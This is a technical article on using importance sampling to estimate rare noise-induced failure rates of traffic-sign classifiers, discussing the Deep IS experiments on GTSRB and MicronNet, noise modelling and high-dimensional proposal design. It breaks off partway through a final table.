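# Estimating rare misclassification by traffic-sign classifiers with importance sampling

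## The failure probability and how importance sampling estimates it

A traffic-sign classifier is a program that assigns a small image of a road sign to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop" or "no entry". Automated vehicles use these classifiers to read road signs. Good classifiers make few mistakes on clean photographs, and developers want to know how often they still fail when the camera image is noisy. If they fail on only about one image in a million, the failure rate is hard to measure. Importance sampling is a standard technique for estimating such low rates. The tester draws images from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then multiplies each failure by a correction factor so that the average still estimates the true rate.

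One of the two things that define the failure rate is the *failure set* S, which contains every input the classifier gets wrong. The classifier receives each image as a list of a thousand or more numbers, so S is a region in a space with that many dimensions, and nobody has a formula for its shape. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues say S may contain, for example, common signs under very heavy noise and sign types that seldom appeared in the training images.

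The other is the *nominal distribution* p, a probability model of the inputs the classifier will meet. The failure probability is then

μ = P(X in S) = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx,

where X is an input drawn from p, and I(x) equals 1 if x lies in S and 0 otherwise. Note that μ belongs to the classifier and the distribution together. Turn up the noise in p and μ rises, although nothing in the network has changed. A failure probability without its p is close to meaningless.

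Estimating μ is different from finding a failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes a system fail (falsification), finding the most likely such disturbance, and estimating the probability of failure. A falsification search can succeed with a single image, which proves only that S is not empty. Suppose one classifier misreads a stop sign in one of every thousand noisy images, and another in one of every billion. If an optimiser finds one misread sign for each, the two results could look identical. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) value the probability because it lets a developer rank alternative designs or compare a machine's risk with a human driver's. Finding failures can still help with estimation, because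 a tester who knows where the likely failures lie can use them to build a better sampling scheme for μ.

### Counting failures

The obvious method is to draw n inputs from p, run the classifier on all of them, and divide the number of failures by n. This is *naive Monte Carlo*. Each draw contributes a 1 with probability μ and a 0 otherwise, so a single draw has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ). The average of n independent draws has the same mean and a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the *relative error*:

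relative error = √((1 − μ) / (nμ)).

It is sensible to measure the error relative to the failure rate, because an error of 0.0001 would be excellent for a rate of 5% but useless for a rate of one in a million. A relative error of 10% requires n = 100(1 − μ)/μ, which gives the middle column below. The last column gives the probability that a test of 100,000 images finds no failures, which is (1 − μ)^100,000.

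| μ | Draws for 10% relative error | Chance of zero failures in 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99,900 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 999,900 | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99,999,900 | 90% |

In every row, the sample is just large enough to produce about 100 failures, which is what a standard deviation of 10% requires. About a third of such tests would still miss μ by more than 10%. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of μ with 95% confidence, the inequality used in the Deep IS papers requires 20 times the sample in the table, or two billion draws at μ = 10⁻⁶. A normal approximation puts the factor nearer 4, but the required sample still grows with 1/μ.

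The number of samples that is practical depends on the system. A hundred million passes through a small image network are tedious but possible. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) describe direct Monte Carlo as often impractical for autonomous systems that make long sequences of decisions in a simulator, because failures are so rare.

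A test that is too small can give a misleading result that looks precise. As the table shows, a classifier with μ = 10⁻⁶ would pass a test of 100,000 images without an error nine times out of ten. The estimate is then zero, and so is the standard error computed from the sample, because all the outcomes are the same. Zero failures in n draws do support an upper limit on μ. Setting (1 − μ)ⁿ equal to 5% gives μ of about 3/n, so a run of 100,000 images without an error is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

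Observing a failure by luck doesn't help much either. In the traffic-sign experiment of Arief and colleagues, μ was about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and naive Monte Carlo produced one failure in its first 100,000 draws. That gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵, which is five times too high. Without that failure the estimate would have been zero, so no result from a test of that size could have been close to μ.

### Drawing from a different distribution

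Importance sampling starts from a small piece of algebra. Take any other distribution q, called the *proposal distribution*, and multiply and divide by it inside the integral:

μ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The integral on the right is an average over draws from q. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the *weight* (statisticians also say likelihood ratio). So the tester draws X₁, …, Xₙ from q, runs the classifier on each, and computes

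estimate = (1/n) × the sum of w(Xᵢ) I(Xᵢ).

Inputs that the classifier gets right contribute zero. Each failure contributes its weight, which is small when q produces that input much more often than p does. If q = p, all the weights are 1 and the formula reduces to naive Monte Carlo.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is μ, if q has positive density everywhere in the failure set S that p does. If q is zero on some part of S, no draw lands there, and the average falls short of μ by the probability that p assigns to that part. The condition always holds when p and q are both normal distributions covering the whole space, because their densities are positive everywhere. This guarantees less than it seems to, as explained below.

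Unbiasedness concerns the average of many runs, and a tester usually has one. The spread between runs depends on the *relative variance*, the variance of a single weighted draw divided by μ²:

relative variance = (1/μ²) ∫ I(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx − 1.

The number of draws needed is the relative variance divided by the square of the target relative error. Some papers call the relative variance itself the "relative error". For naive Monte Carlo, the relative variance is (1 − μ)/μ, which is close to a million when μ is 10⁻⁶. A good proposal reduces it to single or double digits.

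In principle, the variance of the estimate can be reduced to zero. Let q(x) = I(x) p(x)/μ, which is p restricted to the failure set S and rescaled to integrate to one. Every draw from q is then a failure, and every weight is p(x)/q(x) = μ, so a single draw gives the exact answer. However, computing the weight requires knowing μ, which is the quantity the tester wants to estimate, and knowing which inputs belong to S.

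The ideal density is still a useful target. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, point out that the estimate divided by μ is an average of the ratio of this ideal density to the density q actually used. The method's accuracy therefore depends on whether q puts its draws in the failure set S and spreads them over S in roughly the same proportions as p would.

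### A worked example in one dimension

Let Z be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let "failure" mean Z ≥ 4. The failure probability is known to be 3.167 × 10⁻⁵, so we can check the methods against it.

Counting needs 100 × (1 − μ)/μ draws for a 10% relative error. That is 100 × 31,573, or about 3.2 million.

Now take as proposal the normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, written N(4,1). Half of its draws are failures. The weight is the ratio of the two normal densities, which simplifies to w(x) = e^(8 − 4x). Here are three illustrative draws:

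| Draw x | Failure? | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | no | 1.66 × 10⁻³ | 0 |
| 4.2 | yes | 1.51 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.51 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5.0 | yes | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ |

The average of the contributions is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 65% too high but has the right order of magnitude after only three draws. Counting failures in three draws would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero. The draw at 5.0 gets a far smaller weight than the draw at 4.2 because a standard normal variable reaches 5.0 much more rarely than 4.2.

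The required sample size depends on the squared weight averaged over the failures. Completing the square in the exponent turns this integral into e¹⁶ × P(Z ≥ 8), which is 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by μ² gives 5.51, and subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of 4.51. For a 10% relative error, the tester needs 100 times that, or about 450 draws. Counting would need 7,000 times as many.

### Why more failures can mean a worse estimate

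The aim is to estimate the failure probability, and a proposal that produces more failures does not necessarily give a better estimate. The same example shows this below, as the proposal moves further and further to the right.

| Proposal | Share of draws that fail | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), i.e. counting | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| N(4,1) | 50% | 450 |
| N(6,1) | 97.7% | 3,200 |
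| N(9,1) | over 99.9999% | 92 million |

With N(9,1), practically every draw is a failure, but the method needs nearly 30 times as many draws as plain counting. Almost all of μ comes from values just above 4, because a standard normal variable that exceeds 4 nearly always does so by only a little. N(9,1) rarely produces such values. Its typical draw, near 9, has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸ and adds almost nothing to the estimate, while a draw just above 4 would have a weight near 90. In a typical run of 1,000 draws, the lowest value is about 5.8 and the estimate is near 10⁻⁸, which is thousands of times too low.

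The width of the proposal matters too. If the centre stays at 4, so that half the draws still fail, but the variance of q is below one half, the relative variance is infinite, because q falls off so much faster than p that the weights of far-out failures grow without limit. Owen (2018), in lecture slides titled *Monte Carlo*, notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance.

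A tester who saw these variances would be warned. The more serious problem is that the tester has to estimate the variance from the same draws, which may look fine. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a failure set with two separate parts. For example, suppose failure now means Z ≥ 4 or Z ≤ −3, but the tester knows only about the part on the right and keeps N(4,1) as the proposal. The true μ is 1.38 × 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the left, but a draw from N(4,1) falls below −3 only about once in 780 billion tries. In practice, then, all 450 draws will land near 4, the estimate will settle around 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the relative error computed from the sample will be only 10%. The estimate will be too low by a factor of 44, with no sign of this in the draws.

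The estimator in this example is unbiased. About one draw in 780 billion lands on the left, with a weight of around a billion, and over enough repetitions such points bring the average up to the true failure probability. No real test runs long enough for this to happen, so the coverage condition, which N(4,1) satisfies, gives little practical protection. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also warn that a variance computed from the simulated data is an unreliable guide to whether the estimate has converged.

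The theoretical variance can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how many draws are needed. If the unknown part of the failure set is moved from −3 out to −5, it holds less than 1% of μ, and 450 draws from N(4,1) will usually land within 10% or so of the truth without it. Yet the variance formula requires more than 10¹⁷ draws, because it includes the extremely rare draws below −5. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues from cases of this kind that testers should judge a proposal by the chance that its estimate lands close to μ at a realistic sample size, and that leaving out minor regions is often harmless. The paper offers this as a complement to the variance criterion, for use where finding every region is infeasible. However, a tester can't tell from the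 draws alone whether the missed part is at −3 or at −5. That takes some knowledge of where the failures are, which for an image classifier can't come from a formula.

Deep importance sampling (Deep IS) uses a second neural network to build the proposal. The tester first collects a set of inputs and labels each by whether the tested classifier fails on it. A small network, the surrogate classifier, trains on these labels to approximate the failure region. An optimisation program then searches the approximate region for its dominating points, the most probable failure in each part. The proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each of these points, with the same covariance as p. Finally, the tester draws new inputs from the mixture, runs the original classifier on them, and averages their weights, counting non-failures as zero.

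## The noise model placed on the sign images

In the Deep IS experiment on traffic signs, the nominal distribution p is formed by adding random noise to every pixel of a few photographs of road signs. The photographs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of about 50,000 labelled images.

### The benchmark and the tested classifier

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the benchmark, which has 51,840 images of 43 sign types. The images come from about ten hours of video recorded in daylight on German roads in March, October and November 2010. The team kept 30 video frames of each physical sign, so the images show only about 1,700 signs. They also dropped every sign type with fewer than nine usable signs, which helped cut the list from 70 types to 43. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset*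 page, the image files range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels. Users rescale them to the size their network needs.

The test set contains 12,630 of these images. In the 2011 competition, the best entry classified 99.46% of them correctly, while human volunteers averaged 98.84%. Wong, Shafiee and St. Jules (2018), in *MicronNet*, list a network with 99.7% accuracy, which leaves about 38 errors in the test set. Later networks can improve on that by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the benchmark no longer separates good classifiers very well. Newer work such as *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds new datasets and field experiments.

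MicronNet, the classifier in the Deep IS experiment, is a small network designed for cheap processors in vehicles. It has about 510,000 parameters, while the best network of 2018, which reached 99.7% accuracy, has 14 million. Wong and colleagues report that MicronNet is 98.9% accurate on colour images of 48 × 48 pixels. Arief and colleagues used images of 32 × 32 pixels and report 98.7% accuracy, so their error rate was roughly four times that of the best 2018 network.

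### From a photograph to a probability distribution

The tester picks one photograph from each class that the network classifies correctly. These photographs stay fixed for the whole experiment. To produce one random input, the tester draws an independent normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for every pixel and adds it to that pixel's value. The network then classifies the noisy image, and a failure is any answer other than the sign's true class. For photograph x_k with true class y_k, the failure probability is

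μ_k = P( f(x_k + σZ) ≠ y_k ),

where f is the network and Z is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per pixel. Only Z is random. Bai and colleagues had earlier used the same construction on a single image with 784 pixel values.

Arief and colleagues report one failure rate for the whole experiment, not one per class, and do not explain how they combined the classes. The natural reading is that they took an equal average of the 43 values μ_k. Such an average does not show how failures are distributed among the photographs. An average of 2 × 10⁻⁶ could mean that every photograph fails about twice in a million draws, or that one fails 86 times in a million and the other 42 almost never fail.

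The conference paper has results for σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, and in the longer version Arief and colleagues add 1.0 and 0.125. What these numbers mean depends on the scale of the pixel values, which neither paper gives. Here are three common conventions:

| Pixel values | σ = 0.2 as a share of the range from black to white |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20% |
| 0 to 255 | 0.08% |
| Rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 | about 5%, if the original standard deviation was a quarter of the range |

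As a rough check, Wong and colleagues' noise test can be compared with this estimate. They added Gaussian noise to all 12,630 test images and measured MicronNet's accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 98.5% when the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the range, to 96.5% at 5%, and to 92.3% at 7.5%. Even the weakest noise therefore made the network fail on at least about 0.4% of the images, which is about 2,000 times the 2 × 10⁻⁶ estimated at σ = 0.2. The difference may arise because σ = 0.2 is far less than 2.5% of the range, because the chosen photographs are much easier than the average one, or because the 32 × 32 version of the network tolerates noise better than the original. The published descriptions don't give enough information to tell which explanation is right.

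It is also unclear whether pixel values are clipped after the noise is added. The noise can push a pixel below black or above white, and a real camera can't output such values. On a scale from 0 to 1 with σ = 0.2, a mid-grey pixel leaves the range about 1.2% of the time, so an image of 1,024 mid-grey pixels would contain about 13 impossible values on average. If a tester clips these values to the limits and treats clipping as the first step of the classifier, the noise remains normal and the weights remain correct. However, clipping changes the failure set and therefore changes μ.

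Arief and colleagues equate a 32 × 32 image with 1,024 input dimensions, which implies one number per pixel, as in a greyscale picture. The original MicronNet takes colour images, with three numbers per pixel, so it would need 3,072 dimensions. With colour images, the same σ could also describe a milder disturbance, because MicronNet's first layer blends the three colour values of each pixel into one. If it weighted them equally, independent noise on the three would partly cancel, and the noise relative to the picture would shrink to 1/√3, or 58%, of its original level.

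The papers also have a smaller discrepancy in notation. The conference paper gives the noise as N(0, σ²), while the longer version gives it as N(0, σ). Read literally, the latter would make σ = 0.2 the variance and the standard deviation √0.2, or about 0.45. The difference is probably a slip, since both papers report identical results at this setting.

### Clean errors and noise-induced errors

MicronNet misclassifies 1.3% of the clean test images, while its estimated failure probability under noise is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 6,500 times smaller. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that noise makes the classifier more reliable.

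The 1.3% is the probability that the network misclassifies a randomly chosen test image with no noise added. For μ, the photographs are fixed and only the noise is random. The tester chose photographs that the network classifies correctly without noise, so none of the images behind the 1.3% can contribute to μ.

Suppose p worked differently and drew a random test photograph before adding the noise. The failure probability would then be

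0.013 × P(failure, given a clean error) + 0.987 × P(failure, given a correct clean answer).

Noise will rarely correct a misclassification, so the first term is close to 0.013. Even if the second term were as small as 2 × 10⁻⁶, the total would still be about 0.013. Counting failures in about 7,600 independent images would estimate that total with 10% relative error, so importance sampling would be unnecessary. Failures in this experiment are rare largely because p excludes the network's ordinary mistakes.

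μ measures how stable a correct answer is under small random disturbances, and a developer might well want to compare two networks on that. But it is not the chance that the network misreads a sign on the road. The 1.3% error rate isn't that chance either, because it comes from German signs in daylight, and the 12,630 test images show only about 421 physical signs. One sign that the network misreads in all 30 frames adds 0.24 percentage points to that rate.

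### What independent pixel noise leaves out

Wong and colleagues show three test images that MicronNet misclassified, one with heavy motion blur, one with a partly hidden sign, and one with poor lighting. Each of these problems alters many neighbouring pixels together, unlike independent noise. A sticker that covers 5% of a 1,024-pixel image, for example, alters 51 pixels. Under the noise model, the chance that those 51 pixels all shift in the same direction by more than two standard deviations is about 10⁻⁸⁴, far lower than the frequency of stickers on real road signs. If one sign in a thousand has such a sticker, and the classifier fails on one in a hundred of those signs, stickers alone contribute 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, five times the estimate at σ = 0.2.

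Weather and darkness mostly reduce contrast, which makes the same amount of noise more harmful. For a network that normalises contrast, losing a third of the contrast is roughly equivalent to raising σ from 0.2 to 0.3, and in the Deep IS experiment that increase raised μ about 400-fold. Glare can erase part of a sign, and good data on it is scarce. GLARE, a dataset released in 2023, was meant to fill this gap, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that the glare in GLARE's images is mostly in the sky and not on the signs.

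Worn or unusual signs are missing because the tester chose only one photograph per class and the benchmark had already dropped the rarest sign types. A classifier always misclassifies a sign whose type is not on its list, so if such signs make up one in 10,000, they add 10⁻⁴ to μ.

Errors cluster in successive frames of the same sign, so a failure probability per image can't be converted into one per sign without knowing how much the frames have in common. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning entry's errors in 2011, because the network misclassified it in half of its frames. With independent errors at the entry's average rate, that many errors on one sign would essentially never happen. If noise were the only cause of errors and were independent in every frame, a vehicle could nearly eliminate them by taking a majority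 vote across frames. With a 1% error rate per frame, a majority of three frames would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

Finally, μ counts every mistake equally, although some are far more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) assigns each possible confusion between GTSRB classes a severity from 0 to 2. Misreading a speed limit of 20 as 30 scores 1, and misreading it as 50 scores 2.

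Most of these omitted effects would raise μ if the tester added them to p. But if σ = 0.2 means 20% of the range, the noise is probably stronger than what a decent camera produces in daylight, and a realistic level would lower μ.

### Noise that falls as the vehicle approaches

A single σ also ignores distance. Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, modified images of ten GTSRB sign types to imitate a car driving towards a sign at constant speed. If the car reaches the sign at time T, the image at time t has a fraction t/T of full resolution and pixel noise with standard deviation 0.02 × T/t. They divided the approach into six intervals, at the end of which the formulas give:

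| Share of the approach completed | Noise standard deviation | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.120 | 17% |
| 2/6 | 0.060 | 33% |
| 3/6 | 0.040 | 50% |
| 4/6 | 0.030 | 67% |
| 5/6 | 0.024 | 83% |
| 6/6 | 0.020 | 100% |

They then gave every confusion a cost in euros. For each label, their method averages the cost of the worst 10% of outcomes, and it picks the label with the lowest average. This choice is applied only once the risk, accumulated as the vehicle approaches the sign, falls below a threshold. In tests at fixed noise and resolution levels, choosing by risk improved the share of correct driving actions by nearly 20% over taking the network's most probable label.

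The noise schedule is useful for estimating μ because the noise falls sixfold during the approach, so the failure probability depends heavily on when the vehicle has to commit to an answer. If p weighted all distances equally, most failures would come from distant signs, where the vehicle can still correct a mistake. However, Liu and colleagues chose the schedule without fitting it to camera measurements, so its values may be wrong even though its shape is right.

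### Physical parameters and latent spaces

A tester can describe the image by a short list θ of physical quantities, such as distance, sun angle, blur length and the amount of dirt on the sign, instead of disturbing every pixel separately. The tester draws θ from a distribution, a program renders or corrupts the image to match, and the classifier runs on the result. Importance sampling is then done over θ, which might have five or ten dimensions, compared with 1,024 in the pixel model. The weight is p(θ)/q(θ), so the tester does not need a probability density for images. Measurements such as weather records can supply the distributions for some of the quantities.

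Wong and colleagues' noise test gives a simple example with one parameter, the noise level. MicronNet's error rates at its four levels were 1.1%, 1.5%, 3.5% and 7.7%. If 99% of road images were clean and 1% had the strongest noise, the overall error rate would be 0.99 × 1.1% + 0.01 × 7.7%, or 1.17%. The noise in every pixel is still random, but the tester can draw it from its ordinary distribution and change only the distribution of the noise level, so the weight depends only on that level. This works well when the physical parameters largely determine whether the classifier fails, and badly when failure depends on a particular pattern of noise.

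The drawback is limited coverage, because an image that the program can't produce has probability zero, even if the classifier would misclassify it. If θ has no entry for stickers, the estimate includes no sticker failures, and if rendered dirt looks unlike real dirt, the classifier may fail on one and not the other. Synthetic collections such as *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a dataset of German traffic signs, provide material for this approach, but a tester would still have to decide how often each condition occurs on the road.

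A generative model, a network that learns from photographs to turn a short list of random numbers into a realistic image, avoids the need to list the conditions by hand. The list of numbers, called the latent vector, usually has a standard normal distribution, which suits the proposals that Deep IS builds. With 100 latent numbers, for example, the search space has about a tenth as many dimensions as it would with 1,024 pixels, and blur and lighting vary together as they do in the training photographs. Generative models that compute an exact likelihood through an invertible transformation don't provide this reduction, because they need as many latent numbers as pixels. Arief and colleagues describe sampling from a latent space in the longer Deep IS paper, but as a source of dangerous training examples, and they report no results for it.

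Latent sampling loses coverage too, and the gaps are harder to see. A model with 100 latent numbers can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. It also learns least about conditions that were rare in its training data, where many failures may lie. Generated images can also be hard to label. One may show something halfway between a 30 and an 80, leaving it unclear whether the classifier has failed. In the pixel model, the tester knows the true class because the underlying photograph never changes.

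### Why the tail of p matters so much

All of these models require assumptions about events that the data barely cover. The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how much they matter. There, failure meant that a standard normal variable exceeded 4. Replace the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, and rescale it to the same mean and variance:

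| Event | Normal | Rescaled t | Ratio of t to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z ≥ 1 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 0.8 |
| Z ≥ 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 56 |

The two models' probabilities differ by a fifth for an ordinary event and by a factor of 56 for the rare one. A few hundred observations could easily be too few to tell the models apart.

Huang and Lam (2019), in *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, estimated the probability that a sum of 20 or 30 independent inputs exceeds a high threshold. Cutting off the top 1% of each input's distribution changed the estimate by roughly a factor of ten or more in almost all cases. They also built p directly from data. With heavy-tailed inputs and a million observations, 75 of 100 repetitions gave an estimate more than five orders of magnitude too low. They also tested the bootstrap, the usual remedy for limited data, which recomputes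 the estimate on random resamples of the data to obtain a confidence interval. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time for normal inputs, but only 2% to 4% of the time for heavy-tailed inputs, even with ten million observations.

Huang and Lam attribute the difference to how the rare event happens. A heavy-tailed sum becomes large because one input is enormous, so the far tail of each input is decisive, whereas a light-tailed sum becomes large because many inputs are each a little higher than usual. Independent normal pixel noise is light-tailed, so the extreme tail of a single pixel probably matters little.

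However, the overall noise level and the correlation between pixels matter a great deal. Interpolating between the two main results of the Deep IS experiment suggests that a 10% error in σ would change μ by a factor of roughly four to seven. If σ is 0.2 for 99% of images and 0.3 for the remaining 1%, the average failure probability is about 10⁻⁵, five times the value for σ = 0.2 alone. By contrast, in the example with clean test errors, giving 1% of the images strong noise raised the total by only 6%.

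Correlation between pixels can raise the failure probability even more. Suppose a classifier fails when the average brightness of 1,024 pixels rises by 4.6 standard deviations, as measured under independent noise. The probability of that is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If every pair of pixels instead has a correlation of 0.001, far too small to notice in any one pair, each pixel's own distribution is unchanged, but the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 1,023 × 0.001, or about 2. The same rise in brightness then has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴, about 300 times higher.

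More sampling can't correct such errors. It brings the estimate closer to the μ for the assumed p, but doesn't change the gap between that μ and the true failure probability. A tester can, however, check how strongly the estimate depends on p. The recorded draws can be reused for a different nominal distribution p′ by giving them new weights p′(x)/q(x), without running the classifier again. With 1,024 pixels, this works for a change in σ of about 1%, but at 10% the new weights vary too much to be useful. For larger changes, it is better to repeat the experiment at several noise levels, as Arief and colleagues did with four.

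## How a thousand input dimensions affect the proposal distribution

For a 32 × 32 image, the Deep IS proposal is a mixture of normal distributions in 1,024 dimensions, and importance sampling has a poor reputation in so many dimensions. Engineers who estimate how often structures fail encountered this problem first. Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, found that methods which work well with few uncertain inputs may become impractical with many. *Relaxation-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* reports a similar problem with the kind of proposal that Deep IS uses, a normal distribution centred on the most probable failure.

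The complaint is right only in some cases. An idealised classifier with a simple failure boundary is enough to identify those cases, because every quantity can be calculated for it. The shape of MicronNet's real boundary is unknown, so the figures below describe only the idealised classifier. Unless stated otherwise, they use μ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, the value estimated in the traffic-sign experiment at σ = 0.2.

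### Long noise and a nearby boundary

When the noise is measured in units of σ, each pixel receives an independent standard normal number and the clean photograph is at the origin. The length of the noise is the square root of the sum of its 1,024 squared entries. Each square averages 1, so the length is close to √1,024 = 32. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7 because large and small entries average out, so practically every noisy image lies between 29 and 35 units from the clean one.

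Now suppose the failure boundary is flat. The classifier fails when the noise Z has a component of at least β along some fixed direction u, where u is a list of 1,024 numbers whose squares sum to 1. The component u·Z is a standard normal variable however many pixels there are, so

μ = Φ(−β),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For μ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ this gives β = 4.61. The nearest failure is the point βu, only 4.61 units from the clean photograph, about a seventh of the distance to an ordinary noisy image.

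A random noise vector 32 units long has a component of about one unit along each of 1,024 perpendicular directions, so it usually moves the image only about one unit toward or away from the boundary. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes the samples as lying where a very thin shell meets an "equatorial slab". The shell is the narrow range of lengths, and the slab is the narrow range of components along any one direction.

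A typical failure has a component of about 4.8 along u and ordinary noise in the other 1,023 directions. Its total length is about 32.3, just 1% more than that of harmless noise. The nearest failure has the highest probability density of any failure, but a draw close to it would need all 1,023 other components to be near zero, and the chance that the noise is shorter than 4.61 units is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Its average change per pixel is about 0.14σ, so it looks much cleaner than the images in the experiment.

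Some methods that use distance from the origin stop helping when there are a thousand inputs. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, saves runs of the tested system by excluding a "safe ball" around the origin that contains no failures. With two inputs, a ball of radius 4.61 holds all but 0.002% of the probability, so sampling outside it makes failures about 40,000 times more common. With 1,024 inputs, the same ball holds almost none of the probability, so excluding it saves nothing.

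### Shifting the mean to the nearest failure

The nearest failure is a good centre for a proposal even though it is so untypical. The proposal q = N(βu, I), where I is the identity matrix, has the same spread in every direction and shifts the nominal noise by βu, a small move of 4.61 units towards the boundary. This shift adds the component that failures need and leaves the other 1,023 components at their usual sizes. Draws from q therefore resemble real failures far more than the centre of q does.

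The weight of a draw x is

w(x) = exp(β²/2 − β u·x).

Only the component along u appears. In all the perpendicular directions p and q have the same density, which cancels in the ratio. What remains is the earlier one-dimensional example with β in place of 4, and the same calculation gives

E[weight²] / μ² = exp(β²) Φ(−2β) / Φ(−β)²,

where weights of non-failures count as zero. The number of dimensions has dropped out. At β = 4.61 the ratio is 6.2, the relative variance is 5.2, and a 10% relative error takes about 520 draws. Counting failures would take 50 million. The same 520 draws would do for a system with ten inputs or ten million, as long as the boundary is flat and the tester knows u and β.

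Rarer failures also need few extra draws. For large β the ratio is roughly 1.25β, so a failure probability of 10⁻²⁰ would require only about 1,100 draws. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) prove that the relative error for a fixed number of draws grows like ε^(−1/4) as the noise variance ε shrinks, under smoothness and uniqueness assumptions that allow a curved boundary. The flat case agrees, since β grows like ε^(−1/2) and the relative error like √β. One of their examples is a small system of random differential equations solved numerically in 2,000 steps, which gives 4,000 independent normal inputs. They estimated probabilities from 0.19 down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ with 100,000 simulated paths each. Over this range, counting became useless, while the error of the shifted proposal rose slowly.

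### A shift in the wrong direction

A real tester has to find u, and will get it slightly wrong. Suppose the proposal is N(βv, I), where v is a direction at an angle θ to u. The same calculation as before gives exp(β²) Φ(−β(1 + cos θ)) / Φ(−β)². At β = 4.61:

| Angle between v and u | cos θ | Share of draws that fail | E[weight²] / μ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 8° | 0.99 | 48% | 9.6 |
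| 18° | 0.95 | 41% | 52 |
| 26° | 0.9 | 32% | 410 |
| 46° | 0.7 | 8% | 970,000 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1% | 10⁹ |
| Counting (no shift) | – | 0.0002% | 500,000 |

An error of 8° is harmless, but one of 26° multiplies the required sample size by about 80. At around 44° the proposal is no better than counting, and at 60° it is 2,000 times worse, even though it produces failures about 5,000 times as often as counting does. The 60° proposal shifts the noise about 4 units sideways, along the boundary. Real failures usually have a sideways component close to zero, so most of the failures in the sample are of a kind that p hardly ever produces, as with the proposal N(9,1) in one dimension.

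Shortening the shift doesn't make up for a bad direction. For the flat case with normal distributions, Beh and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the penalty from each error in the mean and covariance. The formula contains a term for the angle that no choice of length removes. They consider the direction particularly important because, unless the angle shrinks to zero, the penalty grows without limit as failures become rarer.

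With 1,024 input dimensions, a randomly guessed direction will almost certainly be far from u. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, so each square averages 1/1,024 and a typical entry is about 1/32. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and u behaves like one such entry. It averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, so most random directions are within 2° of a right angle to u. The chance of landing within 26° of u is below 10⁻³⁶⁰. Small errors in the entries also add up. If a tester estimates u with an independent error in each entry, half the size of a typical entry, the resulting direction is about 27° off.

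The noise in a randomly drawn failing image has 4.8 units along u and 32 units in irrelevant directions, so it points about 81° away from u. Averaging the noise of many independent failures cancels the irrelevant part, but it takes about 190 failures to get within 26° of u and about 2,200 to get within 8°. At μ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, collecting 190 failures by naive Monte Carlo would take over 90 million runs, more than it takes to estimate μ by counting. Centring a normal distribution directly on a failing image is worse, because its draws would have noise of length 45, far outside the shell. This is why Deep IS searches for dominating points instead of sampling around the failures it has seen.

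### A proposal of the wrong width

An error in the spread of q does its damage in every dimension at once. Suppose the proposal's standard deviation is s times the correct value in each coordinate. Leaving aside the shift and the failure set, the average squared weight over the whole space is

s² / √(2s² − 1)

per dimension, and the factors multiply. The result is as follows:

| Error in the standard deviation | 10 dimensions | 120 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
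|---|---|---|---|
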